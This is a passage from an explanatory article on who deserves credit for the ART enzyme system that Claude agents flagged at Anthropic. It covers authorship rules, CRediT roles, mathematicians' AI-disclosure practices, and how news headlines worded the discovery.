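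Richard Sever, a co-founder of bioRxiv, took the same view in January 2023. He told *Nature* that authors take on legal responsibility for their work, so they have to be people. A preprint on medRxiv, bioRxiv's sister server for medicine, had just named ChatGPT among its twelve authors. When *PLOS Digital Health* published the paper in February, ChatGPT was no longer listed as an author.

The ART authors may have to answer for the work in several ways. If another laboratory can't reproduce the short RNAs, it will write to Perry or Durrant, who can repeat the experiment or withdraw the claim. If Mestre produces dated drafts, the authors will have to decide whether to revise the preprint and acknowledge him. Journals also expect authors to declare their financial interests, and all six work for Anthropic, which sells Claude.

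Authorship makes scientists accountable for a paper, but it is also how they reward each other, which is why physicists accept very long author lists. In 2015 two teams at CERN published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors, most of whom could not have defended every part of it. Under a rule against AI authors, credit for the agent's observation has to go to one of the people or to nobody. A biologist who comes across "Yoon et al." in a footnote ten years from now will probably assume that Yoon noticed the array.

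At least one venue has tried the opposite rule. Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as first author and let humans join as co-authors. This rule records the AI's part, and the humans can still handle correspondence about the paper. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate what the AI did, because a paper that was mostly human work wouldn't qualify.

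Patent law is stricter than the journals. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and the UK Supreme Court ruled the same way in 2023. To patent a tool made from ART, Anthropic would have to name the people who conceived it, and a rival could then cite the September announcement against the company.

The ICMJE asks authors to disclose their use of AI, in the acknowledgements if it helped with the writing and in the methods section if it helped with the analysis. Yoon and colleagues went well beyond this by putting the agents in the title. Mestre suspects them of understating the humans' role, though nobody accuses them of hiding the AI's.

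### Describing the agents' part with contributor roles

Many journals also print a statement of who did what, usually using CRediT (the Contributor Roles Taxonomy), a set of 14 roles that became an American national standard in 2022. Authors can mark each contribution as lead, equal or supporting. CRediT only describes contributions, and each journal decides who counts as an author, so a statement could in principle include an agent that isn't an author. The most relevant roles for ART would look roughly like this.

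| CRediT role | Claude agents | People at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualisation | Proposed that the enzyme, partner gene and array form one system | Chose the enzyme family and asked for new systems |
| Software | Wrote and ran programs during the search | Built the harness |
| Investigation | Searched the database and read the raw DNA | Did the laboratory experiments |
| Formal analysis | Scored partner families and counted the repeats | Presumably analysed the laboratory results |
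| Validation | Reviewed each other's work and searched the literature | Tested whether the array produces RNA |
| Writing | Wrote 19 internal reports | Signed the preprint |
| Supervision | None | Set up the run and chose ART from the reports |

This is a much fairer record than either the title or the author list, but CRediT has no role for noticing something. The agent's judgement that the array was strange would come under Investigation, together with the collection of enzyme clusters. The step that people argue about most would therefore be recorded only under a routine category. Adding a plain sentence such as "a Claude agent first flagged the repeat array" would fix this.

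Readers would also need to know which model it was and where to find the transcript of its session. A sceptical colleague can ask a human contributor how they came to look at that piece of DNA. Reading the transcript is the nearest equivalent for an agent.

### What mathematicians do

Mathematicians have had far more AI results to credit, and they haven't agreed on how to do it either. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine described the competing practices in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*. Anthropic lists Claude as the author of its mathematics papers, while OpenAI signs its papers with the company's name. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit for humans. In June, Sloman (2026) described it in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein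 in AI use* as proposed rules to keep AI from "overpowering humans in math".

Anthropic names Claude as an author in mathematics but not in biology. This may be because people did the experiments on ART, whereas a model can produce a whole proof. If a computer can check a proof, readers also depend less on an author to answer for it. bioRxiv's policy can't explain why the September preprint doesn't list Claude, because Anthropic released it on its own website and could have listed any author.

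OpenAI's practice lets readers complain to the company, but not to a specific person. The ICMJE lets a group sign a paper as long as the group identifies the members who take responsibility, which a company name alone doesn't do.

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has credited his computer as an author on papers since the 1980s, long before language models, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. This did little harm because everyone knew whose computer it was and that Zeilberger would take responsibility for the results.

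Some mathematicians care more about disclosure than about the author line. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes opening every new paper in two branches of mathematics from 14 to 18 September and noting whether each had an AI statement and what it said. He also set out to politely remind a number of authors of their duty to report their methods. By late November, according to Quanta, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

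In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how AI was used. His own is a good model because it lists the tasks the AI did. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for examples of older computer use in mathematics, searched for legal precedents, reminded him of words he could define but not recall, and helped with the bibliography. He did all the writing. Readers can tell from this list which parts of the essay to check for a model's mistakes, which they couldn't tell from "written with the help of AI".

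Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that evaluators subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit people for what is left. Guo's examples of what might be left include choosing the problem, making "a decisive observation" and taking responsibility for the result.

The rule gives an awkward answer for ART, because the agent made the decisive observation. Anthropic's scientists would keep the credit for choosing the problem, doing the experiments and taking responsibility, but no one would get credit for the observation. That is reasonable for deciding whom to hire, which is close to Guo's purpose, but less useful to someone who wants to know how the array was found.

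Guo also thinks a public disclosure should normally describe what the tools did rather than advertise a product. By that standard, the preprint's title, which mentions unnamed "AI agents", is better than the title of Anthropic's post, which begins with the product's name.

Other mathematicians would like ownership to matter less. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues that the goal is to enlarge public knowledge, whether the discoveries come from humans, AI or both. Etingof and Gerovitch, in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), expect their profession to move away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. They want departments to judge people more by talks, discussion and oral examinations.

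Mestre could benefit from this. He was finishing a doctorate when Anthropic published, and being second to publish at that stage can set back a career. Biology departments still rely heavily on publications when they hire, so it matters to him whose names are on the paper. A hiring committee would learn more about his ability by questioning him for an hour about phage enzymes than from the date on somebody else's preprint.

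### How news outlets worded the credit

Far more people saw a headline about ART than will see the author list, and a headline usually has room for only one subject and one verb. Within a day, outlets had described Claude's role in different ways. The News International's *Anthropic reveals how Claude AI helped discover novel CRISPR-like enzyme* (2026) presented Claude as a helper. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, in India's Free Press Journal, presented it as the discoverer. Rahmoune's *IA : Claude (Anthropic) aurait aidé à découvrir un nouveau système enzymatique inédit* (2026), on the French technology site Clubic, put the verb in the conditional, which French journalists use for unconfirmed claims.

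| Outlet | Date | Who made the find, grammatically | Verb or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, post | 23 September | Claude | discovers |
| Yoon and colleagues, preprint | 23 September | Autonomous AI agents | discover |
| The Next Web, Constantin | 23 September | Claude | found |
| Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle | 24 September | Claude AI | helped discover |
| The News International | 24 September | Claude AI | helped discover |
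| Clubic, Rahmoune | 24 September | Claude (Anthropic) | reportedly helped discover |
| Free Press Journal, Kanchwala | Undated | Anthropic's Claude | discovers |
| Science and Technology Daily, 张 | 26 September | AI agents | autonomously discover |
| Anadolu, in The Express Tribune | 26 September | Claude | discovered |
| New York Times, in The Irish Times | 28 September | Anthropic's artificial intelligence | did it "really make a scientific discovery"? |
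| Smithsonian Magazine, Bassi | 29 September | Its A.I. | discovered |
| CNN, Hunt | 8 October | No one directly | "Claude-led" discovery |
| Anadolu Ajansı, in Turkish | 16 October | Claude | "discovered", in quotation marks |

The wording in every row except CNN's presents Claude or its agents as the finder. 张's headline is the only one that also mentions people. Its first half says that humans gave only a high-level direction for the search.

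Several headlines begin with "Anthropic says", so readers know whose claim it is. The headline of Constantin's article included those words on the page but not in the version for sharing on social media. Somebody who saw only the link would have read a company's claim as an established fact.

Reuters wrote that Anthropic "said its Claude model helped discover" the system, but Anthropic had said that Claude discovered it autonomously. Hunt's story similarly reported Anthropic as saying that its laboratory "had used AI agents to discover" a pattern in viral DNA, which makes the laboratory the discoverer and the agents its tool. Both sentences describe the whole project fairly but misreport what Anthropic claimed. Readers who learned of the discovery this way would have had trouble seeing why biologists were annoyed.

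In three outlets the credit changed between the headline and the next few lines. The News International went from "helped discover" to "discovering", and Kanchwala's article went from "discovers" to "helped identify". In Rahmoune's headline Claude helped, but in the summary below it Anthropic announced that the company itself had discovered the system. The writers or their editors seem to have treated these wordings as interchangeable.

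Small differences in wording also shifted the credit. Anthropic wrote that Claude had "only high-level direction" from its scientists. The News International wrote that the agents worked "with high-level human direction". Without "only", the phrase credits the humans instead of playing down their role.

"Found" is the safest of the common verbs, because an agent did find the array, and finding something doesn't require understanding it. "Helped discover" suits the project as a whole but is misleading about the moment when the agent saw the repeats, since nobody else was looking at that DNA. "Autonomously" suits the search but not the whole project.

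How a writer describes the finding matters as much as the choice of verb. Anthropic wrote on X that Claude had discovered "a previously unknown enzyme system", even though the enzyme had already been studied. The Express Tribune did better by calling the system "previously uncharacterized", as did 张 by writing that nobody had fully characterised it before. Hunt's "unusual pattern of DNA" is better still because it describes only what the agents saw. Kanchwala's headline overstates the finding the most, adding that ART could rewrite the future of gene editing, for which there is no experimental evidence.

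Anadolu's wording became more cautious as the dispute went on. On 26 September it wrote without qualification that Claude "discovered" the system. Two days later its Turkish headline referred to a system that Claude was announced to have discovered, and by 16 October the agency had put the verb in quotation marks. Anthropic changed its wording less. By 28 October its post had a one-line summary in which Claude agents "found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown", but the headline still used "discovers".

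### Three ways to credit ART in one sentence

A textbook caption or a database entry may have room for only a sentence. One option follows Anthropic's announcement:

> Claude agents discovered ART, an enzyme system with an array of DNA repeats, in viruses that infect bacteria.

This gets the most surprising part right, which is that an agent picked out the array before any person at Anthropic had seen it. It leaves out everyone who made the search possible or tested the result. It also uses the disputed verb without mentioning that ART's function is unknown, and readers could think the enzyme was new.

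Another option treats Claude like any other laboratory equipment:

> Scientists at Anthropic discovered ART using Claude, an AI model, to search a protein database.

This matches the author list and identifies people who can answer for the claim. But most readers would wrongly picture a scientist going through Claude's output and spotting the repeats. It also keeps the disputed verb and only changes its subject.

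The credit can also follow the steps:

> Anthropic's scientists set up a search in which a Claude agent noticed DNA repeats beside a known viral enzyme. The scientists showed that the repeats produce short RNAs.

Evidence supports each verb in this sentence, which avoids "discovered". It would also remain accurate after a correction in Mestre's favour, because it doesn't say that the agent was first. But it leaves out his group's claim to have seen the repeats first, which a careful writer would add, and doesn't mention that nobody knows what the repeats do. At nearly 30 words, it is also much too long for a headline. An editor could cut it to "Claude agent spots unexplained DNA repeats in viruses, Anthropic says", but that would leave out the scientists again.
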